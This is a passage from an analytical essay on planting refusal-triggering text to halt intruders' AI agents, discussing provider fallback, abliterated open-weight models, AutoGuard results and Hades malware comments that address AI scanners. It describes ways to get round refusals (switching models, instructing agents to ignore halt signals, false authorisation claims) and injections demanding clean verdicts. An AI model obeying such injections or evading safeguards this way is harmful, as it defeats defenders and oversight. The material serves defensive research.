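Software can recognise a classifier block more easily than a refusal in prose, because the block carries a fixed marker that a harness can respond to automatically. Anthropic returns the block as a successful response, so a harness that looks only for errors may miss it, and the run may then end. An attacker can avoid this by writing the harness to check for the marker.

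### What happens after a block

Anthropic now offers developers an optional feature called fallback, which sends a declined request to a different Claude model and returns that model's answer. In the default mode, Anthropic picks the second model according to the category of the refusal. Developers can also name up to three models from a list Anthropic allows.

Fallback exists because the classifiers make mistakes. Anthropic says that harmless security work and useful life-science work can both set them off, and honest customers still want an answer. But a network owner who has planted a refusal trigger wants the run to end, and fallback can let it continue on another model.

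How often a block ends the run is hard to predict. Anthropic says a flagged request may be declined or sent to a less capable model, depending on the category, and that some categories have no recommended fallback. The company doesn't publish the defaults for each model, so a defender who plants text about biology to trigger a block can't look up whether it will end the run on Anthropic's newest model.

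When a refused request goes to a second model, that model may well stop too. In Anthropic's example, a request that Fable 5 declines on cyber grounds goes to Opus 4.8, and Tracebit's biology text was very effective against Opus 4.8.

When a refused request falls back to another model, it stays blocked only if every model in the chain refuses it. Related models from the same company probably react similarly, so a longer chain may help an attacker less than it seems to.

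After a successful fallback, Anthropic normally sends later requests in that conversation straight to the second model for about an hour. The agent can then keep working without setting off the first model's classifier at every step. It may be a weaker attacker when running on the second model, which still helps the defender.

Anthropic charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, including those about biology, to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale. It doesn't charge for similar refusals about cyber work. According to AWS's documentation, a refusal from Fable 5 on Bedrock, the company's service for renting models, can come with a credit that the customer can redeem when retrying on another model. The credit is meant to save honest customers from paying twice, but it makes a retry cheaper for anyone.

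Automatic fallback to another model happens only after a classifier stop. Rate limits, server errors and refusals written by the model itself don't trigger it. Within a conversation, however, the agent can move past a written refusal more easily than a classifier stop.

### Strings reserved for testing

A service can refuse for reasons other than topic. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, from September 2025, contained a fixed string that developers could send to test how their software handled a refusal. The string had no meaning of its own, and Anthropic had reserved it for this purpose.

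A defender could plant such a reserved string instead of a disturbing passage. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, says that the string stops a run deterministically, while the effect of safety keywords depends on policy and context. If he is right, the string would also work in a long context, which dilutes other planted text. An employee who found it would see only meaningless characters.

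The string is a poor lasting defence, though, because it affects only agents that run on one company's models. It is also fixed and public, so ordinary software can recognise it exactly. Olejnik suggests that honest developers protect their own systems this way.

Anthropic can also easily withdraw a test string, since no real safeguard depends on it. By May 2026, its guidance on refusals no longer included the string. The string may still have worked, but a defender would have no reason to expect Anthropic to keep it working. Text about biology is less certain to trigger a refusal in any one run, but Anthropic would find it much harder to drop its restrictions on biological weapons.

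### Exemptions and changing filters

Customers of the same service don't all face the same safeguards. Tracebit's exemption from Anthropic's cyber safeguards is one example. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says it plans to expand access and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards through its Daybreak program. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) suggest a scale of access from basic registration to full identity checks, with more cyber capabilities for better-verified users.

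Such programs make sense because professional testers need to do many of the same things as intruders. But they also make cyber topics a poor choice for planted text, because an agent with looser safeguards is less likely to react to it. An intruder who stole an approved customer's account would probably get the looser safeguards too. Tracebit avoided this problem by planting text about biology.

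Filters also change over time for everybody, and Anthropic's guidance records some of these changes. In October 2025, *Handling stop reasons* suggested that developers who often met refusals from Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 try Sonnet 4, because it had different usage restrictions. By May 2026, *Streaming refusals* recommended Haiku 4.5 instead. Automatic fallback came later, so within a year the usual response to a refusal went from changing the model by hand to letting the service do it.

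Anthropic describes changes like these to its customers, but network owners have to retest a planted text to find out whether it still works. That requires access to the models that attackers use, and even Tracebit couldn't test Fable 5. Tracebit promises to update its public collection of these texts as it finds more and tests more models, but an update helps only after someone notices that an old text has stopped working.

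### How the attacker describes the task

An attacker who keeps the same model and provider can still get a different response by changing the prompt. Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI security company Irregular, asked three leading models to search cloud storage for files that seemed to contain passwords, download them and then delete the activity logs. All three models refused one version of the request and complied with another that differed only in its introduction.

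Lee and colleagues disguised their harmful tasks in ten ways, but the choice of disguise made little difference to how often planted text halted an agent. The average halt rate ranged from 26% to 34% across the disguises. One kind of planted text almost never worked with any disguise, and including it in the averages narrows this range. Even allowing for that, the disguise mattered much less than the choice of model.

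Telling the agent to ignore halt signals was far more effective, and not only with Grok 4.3. On average across the models, it cut the halt rate of text-only agents from 57% to 16% with AutoGuard's text and from 63% to 8% with the handwritten injection.

This difference makes sense because an instruction about halt signals changes how the agent treats the planted text, while a disguise changes how the harmful task looks, and the agent may already have accepted that task by the time it reads the text. The same instruction might do less against a provider's classifier, which can react to a dangerous subject whatever the user has said about it. This is a guess, because Lee and colleagues didn't test planted text on biology or Chinese politics.

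### Refusing according to the environment

In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents take their setting into account before they start attacking. They gave eight models the same 20 web-security tasks in different settings, five times each.

The agents were often stricter with obvious practice pages than with copies of real sites. In one setting, the practice pages had the addresses of real websites, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every time. In another, the researchers inserted vulnerable pages into copies of real government, hospital, power company and transport operator sites. Here Sonnet 4.5 never refused, GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time, GPT-5.1 Codex 21%, and the other six models 5% or less.

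Jones and colleagues conclude that stating a scope and rules of engagement, as a professional tester would, is very effective at getting a model to comply. Part of the evidence is the models' own explanations afterwards, which may not give the real cause. But many of the models had recognised the sites as real and continued anyway. In only 18 of 800 runs against the realistic sites, the agent did what the researchers wanted: it looked at the target, understood what it was and refused.

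These results support Tracebit's decision to avoid cyber topics. A false claim of authorisation may be enough to get a model to attack, so a planted reminder that hacking is wrong seems unlikely to stop it.

The two groups propose nearly opposite remedies for refusals that depend on what the user claims. Linder and colleagues would ignore the stated purpose and judge the technical content. They rate a request on five properties:

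- how much of an attack it would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise it takes
- how much it could help a defender
- how often honest users ask for it

Under the strictest of the example policies, a model would help only if the risk was low and the defensive benefit was at least moderate. It would refuse the password search no matter what introduction came with the request.

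Jones and colleagues propose that the agent inspect its surroundings before deciding whether to attack. It would always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power and transport systems, always agree to attack obvious practice targets, and judge other targets by context.

That proposal would help network owners more than planted text does now, because an agent would have a reason to stop if the systems merely looked like a hospital's. Agents would also be expected to consider an honest notice that forbids testing. But most companies fall into the middle category, where the agent has to weigh the notice against the attacker's claim of permission. Jones and colleagues accept that agents can't reliably verify such a claim and that anyone can forge the documents.

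The models' judgement is also still poor. When the address wrongly suggested a local test system, they recognised the real website behind it in at most 15% of cases. Linder and colleagues admit that an attacker can get around the content-based policy by dividing an operation into small requests that each look harmless. For example, listing the secrets stored in a cloud account is routine administrative work, and so is reading one. An attacker could also avoid both proposals by choosing a model whose developer had adopted neither.

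### Whether the restrictions will last

The best reply to this variation is that some restrictions will last. Hajdari, in *Could 'banned topics' be the secret to stopping AI hackers?*, argues that a developer can retrain a model to be more relaxed about security questions but can't easily remove political restrictions that exist for regulatory or policy reasons. She calls the sensitive topics a design choice that the developer has to keep.

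This is partly right. A Chinese provider can't drop political censorship just because it inconveniences a few customers, and no large Western developer is likely to start helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic's billing rules also suggest that its biology filter is under less commercial pressure than its cyber filter. As of September 2026, biology was one of the categories where the company measured few false alarms, so fewer customers have reason to want that filter loosened.

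But a developer can keep a restriction without stopping every agent that comes across the topic. The restriction is meant to prevent the model from giving dangerous or forbidden answers, and an agent that finds a paragraph about biology in a password store, ignores it and requests the next secret hasn't given one. The developer could let that agent continue and still have the model refuse every real question about biological weapons.

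JFrog's test suggests that a model can already recognize a refusal trigger without its provider abandoning its safety rules. ChatGPT read a passage designed to look like forbidden weapons material, identified it as a planted prompt and finished the analysis. Nothing in the result suggests that OpenAI had dropped its rules on weapons. Yadav and colleagues cite work showing that language models used for moderation still confuse using a sensitive term with mentioning it. That confusion makes refusal triggers more effective, and developers have good reason to reduce it because it also interrupts legitimate work.

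The duty to restrict a topic also applies only to particular companies. A company serving the same Chinese model from another country may have no reason to run the political filter, although any refusals trained into the model would remain. An attacker can switch providers without waiting for a law or policy to change.

So Hajdari is probably right that biology and politics will outlast cyber topics and test strings as triggers, but how long they will keep halting agents is much less certain. Tracebit has already begun to look for alternatives. In September, its *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* described a text that stops a model without relying on a safety refusal, and the traps it published in October work by deception.

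## When the attacker runs a modified model

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. An attacker who does so can avoid the provider's filter by running the model outside its developer's service, and can remove most of its trained refusals by altering the weights.

### Hosting a model and altering it

An open-weight model comes without the developer's own filters, but it still has its trained refusals. Removing those is a separate step, though people often treat the two as one. For example, in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the security professor Justin Cappos describes the safeguards of an open-weight model as "gone", which is true only of the filters.

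The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that monitoring, classifiers and user bans all require control over access to the model. Refusal training doesn't, but people who have the weights can often reverse it easily.

| How the attacker runs the model | Provider filter | Trained refusals |
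|---|---|---|
| Rented from its developer | Usually present | Present |
| Rented from another company | Depends on the company | Present |
| Downloaded, unmodified | Absent | Present |
| Downloaded and modified | Absent | Mostly gone |

The first step may be enough against some planted texts. The DeepSeek run described earlier seems to have ended at a provider's filter, and because DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, an attacker could run it elsewhere. They wouldn't need their own hardware, since AISI accessed the open-weight models it tested through companies other than the developers.

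The attacker may also not need the second step. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model occasionally refused a cyber task, mostly in reverse engineering, but the refusals didn't persist. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, in which the open-weight model Kimi K3 helped with exploits and offensive operations without refusing.

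An attacker who already gets this much help may well not modify the weights. The model then keeps any refusals it has on biology or politics, and planted text could still trigger them. It might not, though, because the local copy of Qwen in JFrog's malware test read the weapons passage and continued with its task.

### How many refusals remain

Modification doesn't remove every refusal. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) compared older and newer releases of open-weight models after applying the same set of alterations, of a kind usually called "abliteration", to each. An automatic judge then counted refusals on 972 harmful prompts.

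The newer releases did not consistently keep more of their refusals than their predecessors did. With one family of methods, they kept between 1 percentage point less and 37 points more. With another method, the difference ranged from 26 points less to 34 points more. One altered model refused more often than its original.

These results come from a fixed and fairly small search for each model, so an attacker who searched longer might remove more of the refusals. The prompts were also direct requests for harmful help, and a model that still refuses some of those won't necessarily refuse when it finds a strange paragraph in a password store.

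Developers may be able to make refusals harder to remove. Young reviews a training method that cut the success rate of attempts to remove them from Llama 3 8B from 53% to 10%. But in another study he reviews, a different kind of tampering still succeeded 79% to 98% of the time against models trained to resist it, compared with 99% against a model with no defence. Models that are already public also stay available in their old form.

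### AutoGuard against a modified Llama

In the February version of AutoGuard, Lee and Park tested planted text on a modified version of Llama 3.3 70B that had lost most of its trained refusals, and the text worked very well. If planted text worked only by setting off those refusals, it should have had little effect on this model.

| Task | Attack success, no text | Attack success, AutoGuard | Refusals, no text | Refusals, AutoGuard |
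|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting personal data | 88% | 0% | 5% | 96% |
| Writing divisive comments | 86% | 23% | 6% | 72% |
| Scanning a site for weaknesses | 99% | 0% | 2% | 100% |

With the text in place, the modified model refused 89% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the five commercial models. Lee and Park had developed the text on those five models and not on the modified one, so this test was fairer than their main one in that respect, although it used the same ten kinds of disguise.

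Lee and Park explain this by treating the text as a high-priority conditional instruction of the form "refuse if X". The model reads a rule against collecting personal data, recognises that it is collecting such data, and follows the rule. Altering a model to stop refusing leaves most of its ability to follow instructions, so the text can still make it refuse.

Obedience to AutoGuard's text better explains the modified model's refusals than leftover safety training does, particularly since the text for the personal-data task includes an instruction to reply with a refusal. The text is long and insistent, so it could trigger leftover safety training where an ordinary harmful request doesn't. But that can't easily explain why the modified model refused more often than commercial models with their training intact.

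Lee and Park could have settled the question with a few more runs by planting a rule with a harmless condition, such as refusing if the page mentions a library. If the modified model had refused just as readily, its safety training would not have been the cause. They also don't report how the unmodified Llama reacted, or how the modified one responded to their handwritten injection.

If they are right, planted text can still stop a modified model, but no longer by triggering a safety reaction. The text works as an ordinary prompt injection used for defence, and it fails if the agent ignores instructions from strangers. An attacker can tell the agent to ignore such instructions, and doing so greatly reduced halts in the later AutoGuard tests.

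The result may not apply to Tracebit's texts. Many of them include injection wording, which a modified model might obey, but much of their effect comes from an alarming topic. A model that no longer refuses such topics could ignore the text as irrelevant, or answer it and then request the next secret.

Llama 3.3 also dates from December 2024, and some newer open-weight models are better at ignoring planted instructions. Lee and Park assume that the attacker uses a safety-aligned model and doesn't know about the text, so the modified Llama was an extra test outside their threat model.

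There is little later evidence. In July, Tracebit had not yet tested how well modified models attack or how they respond to its strings. Its September text for such models doesn't depend on a safety refusal, which fits the view that defenders need another mechanism against them. The current version of the AutoGuard paper includes a modified model but records only whether agents halt, so it can't confirm the fall in attack success.

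### What the attacker gives up

The most capable models are closed, so an attacker who wants a model they can modify has to use a weaker one. AISI estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber work, based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In its tests through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

AISI compared the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks that require a long chain of steps. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

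The open-weight models did worse on the long attacks. Fully breaking into one simulated network of about 20 machines requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier even then. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks.

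The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models it tested in April 2026. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but was still far behind the leading American models.

A few months matter less if the target is easy. Without planted text, GLM 5.2 became administrator of Tracebit's imitation account in most runs, and with the text it did so only about a tenth as often. If a modified GLM ignored the text completely, the modification would have to cut its success rate by about nine tenths before the attacker did worse than with the hosted GLM. The comparison is rough because the groups were small, but the margin is very wide.

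The open-weight models are also cheaper at the developers' advertised prices, by AISI's calculation. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker who hosts the model pays for hardware instead, which could cost more for occasional use.

These comparisons don't account for any damage from the alteration itself, and the evidence on such damage is indirect. Young cites a study in which altering a model raised its compliance with unsafe requests from 0.10 to 0.47 but its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. For a defender, it matters more that the score didn't fall than that it rose only slightly.

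Some side effects of removing a model's refusals don't show up as lost skill. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) had modified and original versions of a Gemma and a Qwen model predict whether 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall each week. The original models never refused the task, yet across 21,600 decisions the modified Gemma predicted a rise 12 percentage points more often than the original, and the modified Qwen 7 points more often.

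Both modified models still followed the required format. The modified Gemma was slightly vaguer. In 85% of cases, down from 95%, it named a specific price or level that would change its prediction. Both models also used fewer hedging words. An intruder's agent with this tendency might be too quick to treat a decoy as real, but predicting stock prices is very different from exploring a network, which Fafuła didn't test.

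### Which models attackers use

Reports from 2026 mostly show criminals using commercial models. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompt logs from Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini that Cisco's threat-intelligence group, Talos, collected from attackers' computers. Most of the attackers got the models to comply without sophisticated tricks, often by claiming to have permission.

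Such people have little need for a modified model. In one case, however, a censored model refused an attacker's task, and the attacker switched to an uncensored one, which completed it. Biasini presents this as an example of guardrails achieving little. The case also suggests how an attacker might respond to planted text, although the report doesn't link the refusal to anything a defender had planted.

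The logs can't show how common modified models are. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) says hackers work with "mostly closed AI models", but it describes the same Talos collection, which came from tools that mainly use closed models. Someone running a model on a private server would be much less likely to appear in that collection.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) is similarly limited, because a provider can observe misuse only of its own models. Its cases, from December 2025 to August 2026, involve Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

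The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that researchers at Okta, an identity-security company, found more than half a dozen services advertising illegal access to AI models. One claimed to sell access to several Claude models, including Opus 4.8, and its operator could read every customer's prompts. If criminals pay for access despite that risk, some of them evidently think the hosted models are worth having. Their agents would still be subject to the models' trained refusals, and probably to the provider's filters.

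Modified models are widely available to attackers. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a 293-day study of self-hosted models that anyone could reach over the internet. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys found thousands of them, including hundreds whose owners had explicitly removed the guardrails. Criminals could take over the computers running these models and use them without buying any hardware. The study did not measure how many attackers do so.

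### When this matters to a defender

Modified models matter least to a defender who mainly worries about mass attacks. An attacker who uses a rented model to send agents against thousands of companies loses little when one run halts, and may move on to the next target. Planted text could protect such a defender for as long as attackers usually use rented models. The 2026 reports suggest that they do, but can't prove it.

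Modified models matter much more if an attacker wants one particular company. After a halted run, that attacker has a reason to try again with a different model, and can keep a modified one ready. If the defender's text depends on a provider's filter, the attacker doesn't need a modified model and only has to run the same one elsewhere.

The attacker's choice of model also depends on how well the defender's systems are secured. If only the strongest closed models can break in, the attacker has to use either one of those, which may react to the planted text, or a modified model that probably isn't capable enough. Planted text is then useful until open-weight models catch up, which AISI estimates took four to seven months for the models it tested. But an open-weight model can already take over an account as badly configured as the one Tracebit built.

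## When the same text stops legitimate AI systems

An attacker can use a modified model to avoid refusals, but a company that uses AI for ordinary work has little reason to use one. Its systems usually keep their safeguards, so text that triggers a refusal can stop them too. Neither a trained refusal nor a provider filter checks who planted the text or whether the agent reading it belongs to an intruder. Malware authors already aim such text at the AI tools that inspect software, and a defender who plants it can accidentally stop legitimate agents.

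### The Hades malware

Shai-Hulud is a self-replicating worm that has spread since September 2025, first through npm and later also through PyPI, the public registries for JavaScript and Python packages. It steals passwords and access keys and uses them to infect other packages that the victim can publish. The group behind it, TeamPCP, released the source code in May 2026. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) warns that similar code is therefore no longer enough to link a later attack to that group.

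A variant called Hades reached PyPI in early June. The Hacker News (2026) reports 37 malicious files across 19 packages in the first wave. A second wave added 23 more, some of them versions of real packages that researchers use in bioinformatics. *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, a report by the security company Socket, counts 471 malicious package versions across the campaign, with 411 from 106 npm packages and 60 from 37 PyPI packages. Not all of them carried text aimed at AI scanners, and at least one package from the second wave lacked the file that normally contains it.

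That file holds the malware's main program, written in JavaScript, and opens with a long comment. A computer skips comments when it runs a program, so the text has no effect on the malware, but a language model that inspects the file reads it. According to Tom's Hardware, the comment claims that the AI is running without safety rules and then asks for biological and nuclear weapons.

As with the npm file in JFrog's test, the text is meant to trigger a refusal, which may stop a badly designed scanner before it reaches the malicious code further down. Cohen, whose team ran that test, points out that the text's position matters only for some tools. A filter that screens the whole file at once can react to the text anywhere in it, but an agent that reads the file in order is less likely to reach any of the code if the text comes first.

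StepSecurity (2026) describes the Hades comment differently, as an instruction to ignore the code below and report that the package is clean. Zscaler repeats this description and treats a safety refusal as a second way for an AI scanner to fail. Both accounts may be right, since Socket found fake system instructions as well as forbidden content in the comment. The companies may also have examined different versions of the file, since Zscaler lists two.

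Socket, StepSecurity and Zscaler explain what the comment could do to a scanner, but they don't name one it defeated. Cohen's test shows that similar text can make a commercial service refuse. It is unknown whether any company installed Hades because its scanner refused.

### Earlier malware asked for a clean verdict

Malware authors first tried to get a false answer from the model. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a prototype from June 2025 containing text that told AI models to disregard their earlier instructions and report that the file contained no malware. The text failed against some of the models Check Point tried. Hendrik de Bruin of Check Point told The Stack that the program was far below the standard of a state-backed group. His colleague Eli Smadja, in an article collected by the AI Incident Database, called it naive but expected attackers to improve.

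The security company Koi later found a similar attempt in an npm package that imitated a popular tool for checking code. Its code included a sentence, unused by the program, assuring the reader that the code was legitimate. The package had almost 17,000 downloads, but Koi doesn't know whether the sentence ever fooled a scanner. The sentence probably explains few of the downloads, since npm had left the package available for nearly two years after another group identified an older version as malicious.

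As models get better at ignoring planted instructions, text that triggers a refusal may keep working for longer than an instruction to return a clean verdict. But a refusal is easier for the scanner's owner to deal with, because it is recognisably not a verdict, whereas a false clean verdict looks exactly like a true one.

### Failing open and failing closed

A check fails open if it lets things through when it can't finish, and fails closed if it blocks them until it can. An electronic door that unlocks in a power cut fails open, and one that stays locked fails closed. Failing open is right for a fire exit, and failing closed is right for a vault.

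Suppose a company's scanner sends every new package to a language model with a prompt to list any problems. The scanner marks a package as malicious if the reply lists any, and as clean otherwise. A refusal lists no problems, so the package passes, and the scanner might not record an error.

Suppose the scanner checks 1,000 packages. Ten are malicious and contain a refusal trigger. The model refuses to analyse eight of the ten and correctly identifies the other two as malicious. It also refuses to analyse five harmless packages, perhaps because they deal with real biology.

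| How the scanner records a refusal | Marked malicious | Marked clean | Unfinished | Malicious but marked clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As "nothing found" | 2 | 998 | 0 | 8 |
| As an unfinished check | 2 | 985 | 13 | 0 |

The model gives the same replies in both rows, but the company gets a much safer result in the second just by adding a third category and holding back the packages in it. Cohen advises sending those packages to conventional analysis, an isolated test machine or a person. Zscaler advises companies to escalate a file after a refusal and "never clear it".

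The refusal is also useful evidence that a package is malicious. In this example, eight of the 13 unfinished packages are malicious, or about 62%, compared with 1% of all packages. Real figures would depend on how often the model refuses harmless code, but few ordinary packages need to mention nuclear weapons.

Failing closed delays the five harmless packages, and an attacker could fill the queue by publishing hundreds of harmless packages with the same text. If people had to read them all, the company might soon start approving them carelessly. The second check therefore has to be mostly automatic, and it shouldn't depend on a similar language model.

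### Detection that doesn't need a language model

Many older methods fit that description. Socket lists several that the Hades comment doesn't affect:

- matching a file against known patterns
- measuring how random its contents look, since scrambled code looks more random than ordinary code
- analysing the structure of the program
- extracting readable text
- unscrambling the code
- looking for suspicious behaviour

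None of these methods involves a safety judgement about the words in a comment, so forbidden content can't make them refuse.

Besides the scrambled code in the file Cohen examined, the npm package had another plain warning sign. It launched a program during installation, even though it supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data and don't need to run anything.

The way the attackers uploaded the files was also suspicious. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026) reports that they published six Python packages in less than a minute with Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, whereas developers normally use Python tools. Endor Labs says it quarantined all six within 30 minutes.

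The planted text can expose the malware. Koi's scanner flagged the fake code-checking tool because of the sentence addressed to AI models, and Koi's researchers looked into the package's history only after that. Cohen recommends treating any attempt to manipulate an analyser as a warning sign, whatever the analyser concludes.

The attackers have also adapted to conventional scanners. In some of the newer packages, they moved the code that starts the malware into a compiled component, where a scanner that reads only Python source would miss it. Another package contained a loader that searched the computer for the main program, which the package didn't include. According to Socket, this could defeat rules that look for both parts in one package. Conventional methods are therefore a good defense against the refusal trick, but they can still miss the malware.

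### Overloading a guardrail

Planted text can also keep a safety check from finishing, even when no model refuses. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied guardrails that use a second language model to supervise an agent. Before each action, the agent has to wait while the guardrail reads the agent's task, its history and the proposed action, and then allows or blocks the action.

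The researchers planted text in material that the agent would fetch, such as a web page or a document. The text made the guardrail produce a far longer analysis than it needed. They developed the texts on one open model. The same texts increased the analysis length by 13 to 63 times on eight other models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Six older methods for overloading language models increased it by no more than 1.2 times.

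In complete agent systems, the worst delays were 148 times the normal time for a group of cooperating agents, 131 times for a web agent, 36 times for a coding agent and 18 times for a desktop agent. If a guardrail normally takes two seconds, 148 times that is almost five minutes. One document may also slow down agents that never opened it, if they share a guardrail with an agent that did.

A refusal trigger relies on content that the model or provider rejects, and it normally produces a quick response. Text that overloads a guardrail doesn't need forbidden content. The guardrail still works as intended, but takes so long that it is no longer useful. Loosening the safety rules therefore wouldn't fix the problem, and a stronger model might not either, because Zhou and colleagues found that more capable guardrails can produce even longer analyses.

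Limiting the length of the analysis stops the delay, but if the guardrail reaches the limit without a verdict, the system must again either fail open or fail closed. If it fails open, the agent may carry out an action that the guardrail would have blocked. If it fails closed, the attacker has stopped a legitimate agent. Treating the check as unfinished and waiting for a second one works less well here than it does for a suspicious software package, because a user in the middle of a task may not be able to wait.

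Network owners would probably gain little by using this method against intruders. Whoever runs the agent controls guardrails of this kind, so an attacker could switch off one that was slowing the attack.

### What AutoGuard does to honest agents

Lee and Park measured how much their defensive text interferes with legitimate work by inserting it into the websites of WebArena, a benchmark that tests agents on ordinary web tasks. AutoGuard has a separate text for each of the three kinds of attack. GPT-4o normally completes 13.1% of the benchmark's tasks, but with any of the three texts in place it completed between 4.4% and 5%, a drop of about two thirds.

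The text against divisive comments reduced task completion slightly more than the other two, although WebArena doesn't ask agents to stir up political arguments. This makes it harder to believe that a model reads AutoGuard's text as a rule and applies it only when it fits, which is the explanation Lee and Park suggest for the modified Llama. But they report only how many tasks the agent completed, so the long, insistent text could have caused some of the additional failures by distracting the agent without making it refuse.

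The researchers then had a language model rewrite the texts so they wouldn't block harmless agents. GPT-4o's success rate rose to between 13.8% and 16%, slightly above the original 13.1%. A defensive text is unlikely to make an agent better at its work, so differences of two or three points are probably due to chance or the set-up. The earlier drop of eight or nine points is harder to explain that way.

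The gentler wording also weakened the defence against some hostile agents. Lee and Park report that refusals fell by more than 10% in three of the five models. The table gives each model's average over the three kinds of attack.

| Model running the hostile agent | Refusals, original text | Refusals, gentler text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 68% |
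| Grok 4.1 Fast | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-5.1 | 56% | 59% |

GPT-4o's average hides a large drop in the personal-data task, from 91% to 67%. Over all five models, refusals fell from 81% to 72%.

Lee and Park conclude that stopping hostile agents inherently conflicts with sparing honest ones. Their results support this for Claude and Gemini, but not for Grok or GPT-5.1, which refused about as often with the gentler text. The evidence is also limited because GPT-4o was the only model they tested on harmless tasks, and it failed most of those even without the defensive text. A more capable agent might better recognise that the text doesn't apply to its task, or it might follow the text more strictly.

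Still, some conflict is likely, because a text can spare honest agents only if the model can tell honest work from an attack, and a hostile operator can describe an attack as honest work. Every hostile request in Lee and Park's tests was disguised in some such way. The original text avoids the problem by stopping nearly everyone, including legitimate visitors.

Lee and Park would accept stopping some legitimate systems, since their aim is to stop malicious agents. They suggest that website owners plant the text only on sensitive pages, such as member directories and administration panels. This is sensible for an administration panel, which few outside agents have reason to open. But people may well ask an assistant to find a professor's email address in a university's staff directory. If the assistant stopped, they might not learn why, because AutoGuard normally hides its text from human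 visitors.

### Keeping honest agents away from the text

Text in a cloud account's decoy secret should cause less trouble than text on a public page, because no legitimate task requires reading the secret. But the text can still stop a legitimate agent that does read it. Tracebit (2026), after all, first screened its texts on agents doing routine maintenance.

Some legitimate agents also have good reasons to open every secret. A company might use one to find passwords that are due for replacement, or to move all its secrets to another account. An AI system that investigates security alerts might open the decoy that raised the alarm, then stop just when the security team needs it.

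A defender can reduce this risk by choosing text that affects only models the organisation doesn't use. A company whose agents all run on Claude could plant the Chinese political text and leave out the biology text. But it would have little protection against intruders who use Claude, and the 2026 reports on criminals' AI use describe many who do. The company may also not know which models its contractors and software suppliers use.

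The company could also tell its own agents which secrets to skip. But an intruder who obtained those instructions would have a list of the decoys and could give it to an attacking agent.

A safer approach is to give each legitimate agent permission to read only the secrets it needs. AWS then refuses any request for the decoy before the agent receives the text, and nobody has to write down which secret is fake. An intruder who steals that agent's keys can't read the decoy either, so the planted text won't stop them, but the same permissions block them from the real secrets the agent didn't need.

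## Human attackers and controls that bind every attacker

Permissions like these work the same way whether a person or an AI agent holds the stolen keys. A refusal trigger affects only a language model, so its value depends on how much of the attack a person carries out or could take over. An attacker may work by hand, direct an agent and step in when it stops, or leave an agent running unattended.

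### A person attacking by hand

A person who opens the decoy secret sees an odd string and carries on. No AI agent is involved, so P(A) is zero, which makes the earlier product zero. Smith concedes that a context bomb won't stop a human who reads it, but says it doesn't need to, because "by then they've already triggered an alert".

That is true, but an ordinary canary with no planted text would have raised the same alert. Canaries do detect human attackers. Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI-driven or agentic cyberattack?* (2026) says the company's canaries detected two red-team exercises at Riot Games. But an alert doesn't stop a human attacker either, so the defender still has to act on it.

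Many intrusions still begin with ordinary human methods. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Intruders got in by exploiting a software flaw in 32% of cases, by voice phishing (persuading staff over the phone to give access) in 11%, and through an earlier compromise in 10%. SecurityWeek reports that in cloud intrusions, which are closer to Tracebit's tests, voice phishing was the most common method, at 23%, while insiders accounted for 14% and exploits for only 6%.

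Kutscher says Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and traces the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. But P(A) can't be estimated from these figures, because they only show how intruders got in. A caller who tricks a help desk into resetting a password can then give that password to an AI agent.

They also describe 2025. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that by November 2026, Google's analysts had seen attackers let agents run whole stages of live intrusions. The intrusions still relied on familiar methods, such as using stolen credentials and exploiting unpatched systems.

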